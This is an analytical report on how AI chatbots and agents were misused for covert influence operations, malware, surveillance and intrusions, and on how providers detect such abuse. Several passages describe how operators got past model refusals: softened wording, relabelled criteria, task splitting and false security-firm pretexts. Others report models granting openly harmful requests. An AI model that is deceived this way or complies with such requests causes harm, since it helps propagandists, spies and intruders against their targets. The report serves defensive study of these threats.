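Investigators use the Breakout Scale to rate how far such campaigns spread. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. "Breakout" means that people outside the operation spread its content to communities where the operators did not put it.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
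|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Chinese posts about American data centres |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | A French firm's invented news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout | Posts from the Russian operation "Fish Food" |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under false names |
| 5 | Public figures take it up | A Russian hoax in Peru |
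| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of the cases here |

The scale records the furthest point that any of the content reached, which can differ a lot from the number of people who saw it. Operation "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites ran some of its articles. One post from "Fish Food" got over 150,000 views, but OpenAI rated that operation Category 3.

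None of the scale's categories measures whether anyone changed their mind, and companies also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. A strict reading of the scale would put the operation in Category 2.

### One story on seventy websites

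The French case shows every stage of producing propaganda. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency that seemed to take whichever political side its customers paid for.

In mid-2025, the operators registered web addresses for about 70 news sites within ten weeks. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms but ran on one shared system. Software then sent Claude requests for articles in a fixed format, with a set length and links to other pages on the site, partly to help the sites rank higher in search results. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' reports for a particular country and political leaning.

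The operators used the chatbot to slant the same report in opposite directions for different audiences, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context. They published the results under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the articles and shared them.

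The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so the weak response may partly reflect how new the sites were.

Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It found 318 articles about Congo, most of them favourable to the Congolese government. They made up under 4% of the total, but the network's most popular page was also about Congo. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each site's region.

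Real news agencies also rewrite stories for readers elsewhere, and opinion writers take sides. A single request from this network could have come from an honest publisher, and Anthropic mentions no refusals. The deception was much easier to see in the account's activity as a whole, because an honest newsroom has no reason to publish one story with opposite slants under invented names.

### Fabrications, refusals and softer wording

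An operator in rural Bangladesh did less to disguise the work, running a program called "fake_news_3.py" that had Claude produce batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and smeared its opponents as foreign agents. The operator planned to turn them into livestreams for villagers with limited literacy, and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake".

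Claude produced at least 300 of these stories through 29 accounts, and Anthropic reports no refusals. Anthropic doesn't quote the program's instructions, so Claude may never have seen the words "fake news". Even so, a request to invent news about real politicians, repeated about a hundred times, is hard to mistake for journalism. Claude seems to have granted an openly harmful request without a jailbreak.

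Claude refused parts of a Malaysian project that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation as a service while presenting its platform as a defence against disinformation. The platform used census and voter data to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and ran an invented news site, "Malaysia Pulse". One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 and could not verify the view counts on the operators' dashboards.

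The operators also had Claude work on dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude recognised one dossier as material for political defamation, refused some of the work, and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated blander wording and kept working towards the same capability.

This was a jailbreak only in the broad sense, because the operators got around Claude's refusals by hiding a purpose it had already identified. The case is therefore a poor example of harmless-looking requests, even though much of the platform was ordinary software such as dashboards and databases.

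The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator produced material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal seems to have prevented the worst part of the request, because a vague accusation is less dangerous to a particular person than one that names them.

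When Claude flagged claims as unverified, a user working for Russian state media told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. An honest editor who had checked the facts might give the same instruction, and Claude could not verify whether anyone had checked them.

### Reports for the boss

Propagandists also have managers, staff and budgets, and many of their requests to chatbots concern these. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (June 2025) reported that Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their own work. The Central African operator had Claude write job descriptions, criteria for scoring employees' articles, and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator did the scoring without Claude, then asked it to recommend whom to keep and whom to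 dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically biased, the operator kept the biased criterion but gave it a neutral name.

The operators of "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for unidentified superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports described efforts to damage Ukraine's reputation and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

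They also described a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which the operators seem to have controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The reports covered pay scales, hiring and dismissals, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that these employees produced much of the centre's published research.

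Besides clerical work, the operators had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny. People can ask for fictional scripts for innocent reasons, but there are few honest reasons to forge a leak about a real crisis.

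A refusal may achieve little when the operators have other tools, as a Chinese case shows. In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The proposed plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to help, according to OpenAI.

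At the end of the month, the same user came back with a status report clearly about the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. This time ChatGPT complied. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without it, and the user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the organisation ran on its own computers. The reports called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

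The status report revealed more about the operation than a propaganda post would have, so missing context does not explain why ChatGPT edited it. But polishing a report on finished work adds little to the harm, and the user's openness let OpenAI connect the reports with activity elsewhere. For example, OpenAI found a fake obituary of a living dissident that matched a tactic described in them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, made a similar point to NPR about "Dark Clark", saying that the operators wanted to save themselves some work and that this helped get them caught.

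### Who saw the posts

The "Fish Food" operation comes close to a natural experiment on reach. Its operators supplied content to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

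OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text. This is plausible, but it rests on six tweets with different wording. The larger account had about 730 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the wording or the way X recommends posts.

Campaigns that start with new accounts usually do badly. The posts against Takaichi that OpenAI could find had almost no engagement. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user admitted in a report that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

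OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that did no better, both of which OpenAI rated Category 1. In one, operators posing as ordinary Americans complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They often linked to genuine news stories, so the posts deceived people mainly about who was speaking, as fake reviews do. ChatGPT wrote the comments but refused to produce personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Nimmo told reporters that the campaign had joined an existing debate and showed no sign of success, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI needs data centres, and the second campaign's network spread false claims about the company's security, so OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the threat. Its finding that the campaigns failed is more credible as a result.

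Anthropic banned four accounts whose users worked on material for Russian state media outlets such as Sputnik and RT. They used Claude for newsroom work, to translate, rewrite, and produce headlines and captions. The material that Anthropic could match to published content ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its operator's content daily. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach among its nine cases came through state media, but these outlets already had listeners and could have filled the same airtime without Claude.

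### Articles in other people's newspapers

Other operators reached readers by getting established publications to carry their work. A Russian operation that OpenAI named "No Bell" placed commentaries on African news sites, many under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The photograph used for Godsin matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

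Iranian operators did this on a larger scale in "Bogus Bylines", which OpenAI disclosed together with "Dark Clark". They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which few people noticed. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

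The total overstates how many editors they fooled, because one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anybody can publish without prior review. But Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write convincingly enough for such outlets a few years ago. If so, the chatbot not only saved these operators time but also improved their English enough to get articles past editors who might otherwise have rejected them.

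OpenAI gave the highest rating to "Dark Clark", the only operation it has placed in Category 5. Its operators said they had posed as Lima's regional education authority in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

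Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the operators had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that OpenAI warned against taking their reports at face value. In this case, press coverage independently supports their account. But the success came from a false sender's address and a well-chosen provocation. A person could write such an email in a few minutes, so a chatbot would have saved hardly any work.

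OpenAI says that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed since 2024, those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The comparison covers only operations that used OpenAI's models and that its investigators caught, but Anthropic's cases suggest the same pattern.

### Whether the text persuades

Threat reports can show where a text spread but not how readers responded to it. In *Generative Propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack, Linvill and colleagues studied the output and persuasiveness of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-linked campaign. They compared the site before and after it started using OpenAI's models in September 2023.

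After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed Americans articles from both periods and found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the older ones. Because the study compared only one site before and after the change, some of the growth in output could have had other causes, such as a larger budget.

An earlier experiment in the same journal compared the texts more directly and found that GPT-3, now a very old model, was nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues had Americans read either real foreign propaganda or articles that GPT-3 wrote to make the same points. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

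Conversation gives a model more opportunity to persuade. In the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

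In all these studies, researchers gave the text to the participants, whereas most of the propaganda in the threat reports had hardly any readers to persuade. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

### The case for worrying anyway

When text is cheap to produce, an operation can succeed even if almost all of its articles fail. Suppose that one article in a thousand gets picked up by a real newspaper. An operation that can afford only 100 articles will probably get nothing, while one that produces 8,913, as the French network did, can expect about nine successes. But this calculation assumes that every article has the same independent chance. The evidence from "Fish Food" suggests otherwise, and one good pitch to an editor may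 achieve more than thousands of articles on sites that nobody visits.

Operators may also be preparing for later campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed research organisation in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. Its posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. OpenAI still considers it significant because the operators had created a credible-looking institution that they could expand.

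The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* states that the operation used ChatGPT to build a fake institute. But OpenAI found that ChatGPT mainly wrote social media posts promoting the institute, along with some posts and logos for related Telegram channels. None of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that investigators sampled were copied from work published elsewhere. The case is a good reason to worry about fake institutions, but the copied articles did more than ChatGPT to make this one look real.

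Some propaganda may not need human readers at first. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. If an assistant repeats a claim from one of these reports, the site's visitor numbers will not show how many people received it. So far, the evidence shows only intent, and someone would have to test the assistants' answers to show that the method works.

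Reach is also a poor measure of harm when an operation targets particular people. Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 messages, compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sorted their targets by details such as city, occupation and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation only Category 2, but a private conversation with an impersonator could be more dangerous for someone in Iran with an arrest record than a widely viewed propaganda post.

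## Coding help for malware and intrusions

A propagandist can post an article as soon as a chatbot has written it, but code usually needs more work before it can hurt anybody. Malware is malicious software that spies on, damages or takes over the computers it runs on. People who ask a chatbot for help with malware often get only one part of it. They have to get the other parts from other conversations, free software or their own work, and then make everything run together on a victim's computer.

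### Ordinary parts, assembled elsewhere

A company's IT department may use remote-control software to repair an employee's laptop. A hacker who takes over the laptop uses a program that does much the same things, such as showing the screen and copying files. The employee agreed to the first program but doesn't know about the second. A programmer working on either could ask a chatbot the same questions, because the employee's consent is not part of the code.

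Many other parts of malware also have honest counterparts.

| Kind of component | Honest use | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | IT support | Operating a victim's computer |
| Access to saved passwords | Moving to a new browser | Breaking into a victim's accounts |
| File copying and uploading | Backups | Stealing documents |
| Login page | Any website with user accounts | Collecting passwords under a false name |
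| Disguised code | Protecting commercial software from copying | Hiding malware from security software |

Some of these parts are more ordinary than others. Millions of websites need a login page, but few programmers need to hide a program from security software. Those who do include penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them. Requests for such code can therefore be honest, but the share made with bad intentions is probably much higher than for login pages, so refusing them would affect fewer honest users.

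A chatbot returns code as text, which the user copies, changes and tests on another computer. The provider sees the request for each part, and perhaps the error messages the user pastes back in, but not the finished program or its victims.

Banning a user does not remove code the user has already saved. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had relied mainly on Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence agency, built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work on Claude but did not affect the platform, because it runs on the agency's own computers with other models.

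### Refused programs and supplied parts

The Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report used several ChatGPT accounts to work on a remote-access trojan, which secretly gives an intruder control of a computer, and on programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The developer seemed to belong to a criminal group, since evidence of the work appeared in a Telegram channel for such groups.

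ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests for malicious programs, including a keylogger (which records what a person types) and exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The developer then typically asked for building blocks, such as code for converting programs, handling browser data and transferring files. OpenAI thinks the developer probably assembled these into malware elsewhere.

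Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows and long rounds of debugging. Others were routine tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. The developer returned to the same code across conversations, which suggests a continuing project rather than occasional experiments.

OpenAI's description of the building blocks as "not inherently malicious" is fair for code that transfers files, but less convincing for code that disguises programs from security software or gets past Windows' security warnings. OpenAI lists both among the things the developer worked on with ChatGPT. A penetration tester might want either, but an ordinary programmer rarely would. OpenAI is therefore somewhat generous to its own safeguards when it summarizes the requests in its cyber cases as generally innocuous.

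The Korean-language accounts in the same report are a better example of requests that look ordinary. Each account kept to one narrow job. One set up private network connections, another worked on add-ons for Apple computers, and someone had ChatGPT write a sample privacy policy for an app store. But the group also worked on scripts to extract passwords and on imitations of the pages that ask visitors to prove they are human.

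OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. It could not confirm that the operators were North Korean, although their language, working hours and interests were consistent with that. OpenAI does not describe a particular refusal in this case.

OpenAI found no new capability in either case, or in "Phish and Scripts", whose operators also had ChatGPT debug their tools. For the Russian-speaking developer, it judged this by whether ChatGPT had supplied anything the developer could not have found in several public sources. This test is narrow because it ignores the time a chatbot saves. Honest programmers pay for chatbots to save time, even though public sources contain most of what they learn from them.

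### Two Iranian cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar refusals and gives more detail about where they failed. In one case, the company banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work.

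The Qom unit's main product was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. The unit also used Claude to help build a tool for linking phone numbers to names and a fake page for collecting national ID details. The other unit used Claude to build a web interface for "Arman", a shared system of files on individuals. Each file covered a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action".

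Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, according to Anthropic, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Missing context only partly explains this. A web interface is routine work, but Claude built this one from the system's own source code, so it probably had some indication of what the files contained. A page that collects ID details under false pretences is suspicious whoever runs it. One unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets in a project that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, which is hard to distinguish from the profiling Claude refused.

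In the other case, an Iranian developer used Claude through free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude helped build fake login pages, web pages that posed as tools for avoiding censorship, and malware that recorded typing and took screenshots. The targets were people inside Iran, and much of the spying focused on the messaging app Telegram.

Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. The developer also split projects into web development tasks that each looked benign, and Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when these tasks arrived in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

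Even without task splitting, a 90% refusal rate does not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, so real attempts are not independent. But a developer who gets one answer can save it and doesn't need to ask again.

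Claude also helped this developer build malware that included a keylogger, a kind of program ChatGPT had refused to write for the Russian-speaking developer. Anthropic does not explain how the developer obtained the keylogger. The developer may have asked for it openly, since Claude granted a tenth of such requests, or may have asked for smaller pieces whose combined purpose was less obvious.

### How the cases count

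None of the four cases is known to have involved a prompt crafted to defeat refusals, so none is clearly a jailbreak in the narrow sense. Whether they are jailbreaks in the broad sense is less certain, because that depends on why people divided up their work.

| Case | What the model refused | What it supplied | Jailbreak in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking developer | Openly malicious programs | Parts, including code for disguising programs | Probably, because the developer turned to parts after refusals |
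| Korean-language accounts | No specific refusal described | Ordinary development work and some password tools | Only if the accounts divided the work to hide its purpose |
| Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many surveillance tools | Unclear, because Anthropic describes no trick |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Malware parts and fake pages | Yes, through task splitting |

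The broad count could therefore be from one to four. The Korean-language accounts may have specialised to keep OpenAI from seeing the whole project, or because different people did different jobs, as in any software company. Neither definition covers the openly malicious requests from the Iranian developer that Claude granted without being tricked.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Four cases are too few to show which uses of a chatbot are common among hackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, gives a broader view, covering the year to March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts.

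The 832 accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned in that period. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough recorded activity to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Someone who asked for one harmless-looking function and left would be unlikely to appear in the study. Its percentages therefore describe people whom Anthropic caught and who probably left more evidence than the average hacker.

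For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. The largest group of techniques was "develop capabilities", which mostly meant writing malware, and 574 accounts (69%) had used Claude for it. About 65% had asked for help disguising files or information. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network. Most of these hackers, like those in the four cases above, were using Claude to prepare tools rather than to work inside a victim's systems.

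About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write code, edit files and run commands. Programmers also use Claude Code for everyday development, so this does not mean that 80% had an agent carry out an attack. Accounts that used only the chat window, only the programming agent or only a direct software connection had risk scores too similar to tell apart.

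#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 based on three things: the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

If the factors are multiplied, the whole risk is zero when any factor is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. But Guru and colleagues wanted to decide which accounts deserved attention, so they added their three components instead.

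Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal gets 20 points for threat and 30 for the model's contribution to working malware, but 0 for impact because investigators find no victim. Adding the scores gives 50, which flags that a criminal has obtained working malware, while multiplying them gives 0. Adding can also flag a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous program.

An account can get a high score without having hurt anybody. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise in scores is therefore not evidence of a similar rise in damage.

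#### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise to more people asking for help with live operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could raise the scores even if hackers did nothing differently. Anthropic may have become better at finding dangerous users, or it may have recorded more about each user and so had more evidence for a high score. Ruling this out would require applying the same detection methods to both periods, which Guru and colleagues do not report doing.

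The techniques changed less than the scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Searching a system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing capabilities fell by 12%. These shifts support the idea that hackers were moving towards live operations, but they are modest.

The change may also look bigger because of where the boundary between low and medium risk falls. A third of the accounts were above it in one half and more than 50% in the other, so it must lie near the middle of the scores, where a small increase can move many accounts across. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that fewer than 1% of 793 actors in a slightly earlier version of the data were rated high or critical risk, so the rise was mostly from low to medium.

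### When an agent carries out the intrusion

Using an agent to break into a network gives the model's provider much better evidence of the user's purpose than asking for a piece of code does. The user has to tell the agent where the network is, and the agent then runs commands there, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The target's name, the stolen passwords and the copied files can all pass through the model. Someone who only wants code can keep the target and the finished malware out of the conversation.

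Some operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report gave their agents a general goal, such as collecting data from a list of organisations, and left the details to the model. Such an instruction reveals far more about the operator's purpose than a request for a file-transfer function. Even when the instruction is vague, a series of commands against a foreign ministry's mail system is hard to mistake for ordinary programming.

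A penetration tester's agent may run the same commands as an intruder's, but with the owner's permission, and the contract granting it is outside the conversation. That is one reason providers have begun to verify security workers. Intruders can also have one agent divide an intrusion among many others, each given only a small task. The provider can still connect the tasks if they all belong to one account.

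Several groups ran their agents with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and tell the provider whom to bill. Their activity then appeared under the name of the key's rightful owner. An agent can make an intrusion's purpose easier to see, but the provider may still connect the intrusion to the wrong person.

An intruder's purpose is more visible, which gives them more reason to deceive the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic says the attackers jailbroke Claude, meaning that they split up the tasks and posed as a legitimate security firm.

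Anthropic says much less about how the operators in its September cases got Claude to take part. They may have used similar deceptions, or Claude may have followed openly harmful instructions. Better refusals would help with openly harmful instructions, but a deceived model needs better evidence about whether the user's story is true.

### New capabilities or faster attacks

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, in speed, scale or skill. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measured different aspects of it, though their findings seem to disagree. OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers abilities they could not have had otherwise, and in October 2025 it reported finding none. In September 2026, Anthropic described large gains after looking at the speed, scale and depth of hackers' attacks.

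The companies largely agree that the techniques were not new. Anthropic says that none of the operations it reported depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attacks relied on familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used data on Anthropic's banned accounts, came to a similar conclusion. When hackers had AI help with malware and other tools, the median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

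But a familiar technique can do more damage when somebody uses it more often. The expected number of successful break-ins is

n × s,

where n is the number of organisations attacked and s is the chance of success with each. Suppose a hacker working by hand attacks five organisations a month and gets into 20% of them, for an average of one break-in. With agents, the same hacker attacks 50 and gets into only 10%, for an average of five. These numbers are invented, but they show how uplift can be large even if the agent knows nothing new and is a worse hacker than the person using it.

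Defenders are slow to fix known flaws, which makes this more likely, because a hacker who can attack many organisations before they do so has little need for a new technique. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of a set of critical flaws that hackers were known to be exploiting in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

In one of Anthropic's cases, from the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets in Europe, and got into at least 14. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a website where visitors could look up people connected with a political movement. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a single stolen access code to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

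These results are impressive, but Anthropic has no comparison with what the same people could do without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and skilled hackers could already move quickly through poorly protected networks before AI agents existed. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would previously have required teams is an expert judgement. It is more persuasive for the activist, whose website alone would normally be a substantial software project, than for an established criminal group.

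Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This weak link suggests that hackers didn't need to be experts to get dangerous help from Claude. But the study includes only people Anthropic caught, and the best hackers may be the best at avoiding detection.

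In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude did more than speed up the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search security products for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. Attacking a software flaw is an old technique, so these cases fit Anthropic's statement that nobody relied on an entirely new one. But the flaws could not have been looked up in a public source, so the cases might well have failed the test that OpenAI applied in 2025.

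Verizon's measure has the same limitation. It counts how many existing pieces of malware use a technique, which is little indication of whether defenders will recognise a new program that uses it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, automatically rebuilt it. Each new version could evade detection for a while even if the technique was decades old.

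Timing explains part of the difference between the companies. OpenAI's three cyber cases date from 2025 and mostly involved people asking for code and text. Anthropic's run from December 2025 to August 2026, used newer models and often involved agents. Verizon's report, whose main data end in November 2025, also warns that AI's role in finding and exploiting flaws was growing in 2026. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report covered only influence operations, so it did not revisit the company's earlier finding. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stated that AI was changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity. It is a policy document, not a study of misuse, but its emphasis is close to Anthropic's.

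Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, which makes large gains look more typical than they are. Both companies also have commercial reasons to prefer their own account. OpenAI's finding of no new capability reassures its customers and regulators, and Anthropic's report that one person did the work of a team with Claude advertises the model as well as warning about it.

OpenAI's conclusion is plausible for the developers it described, who knew roughly what they wanted and got help writing it. It should not be extended to agents that run whole intrusions, which do seem to increase speed and scale, though nobody has measured by how much. Greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater damage. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data, and Anthropic reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious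 break-ins.

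## How providers find abuse that looks harmless one request at a time

A month of requests from one account may show whether the sender is a plumber or a fraudster, even when a single request to translate a payment reminder does not. A plumber's requests will probably mention boilers and a single company name. A fraudster may ask to translate the same reminder from a plumber, a dentist and a law firm, all with the same bank details, which few honest people would need.

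A provider can take weeks to decide whether to keep a customer, while a model has only seconds to answer or refuse a request. The provider can also use evidence that was not available to the model.

### From requests to accounts

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers alongside a conversation, each looking for one type of harm, and also acts against whole accounts. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described human investigators who search for fraud and act on the account or accounts behind it.

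Repetition is one sign of abuse that providers can see only by looking at an account's requests together. Anthropic banned a user in China, probably a government contractor, whose software used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Although people often use chatbots to summarise news, the fixed format and daily volume suggested a bureaucracy, and the briefings listed dissidents and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Anthropic then linked a second group of accounts to the same contractor through shared technical infrastructure.

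Investigators also compare what a model wrote with what appears online. They found an X post from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. For another Russian outlet, RIA Novosti, they found headlines that differed slightly from Claude's, which is weaker evidence because two editors can write similar headlines about the same event. This method works only for published text, not for messages in private chats, such as a scammer's translated love letter.

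Older journalism can help providers work out what an account is for. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building software to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance company. The software closely resembled a product in a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Anthropic found that the project was at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used the later stages described in the brochure against real targets.

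### Combining several signals

In the earlier example, 2 of 1,000 people who asked for the translation were fraudsters, and a signal 18 times likelier from a fraudster than from an honest user left only a 3.5% chance of fraud. Further signals can raise that chance a great deal. The easiest way to combine them is with odds, which compare the number of fraudsters with the number of honest users. The odds start at 2 to 998, or 1 to 499, and each independent signal multiplies them by 18:

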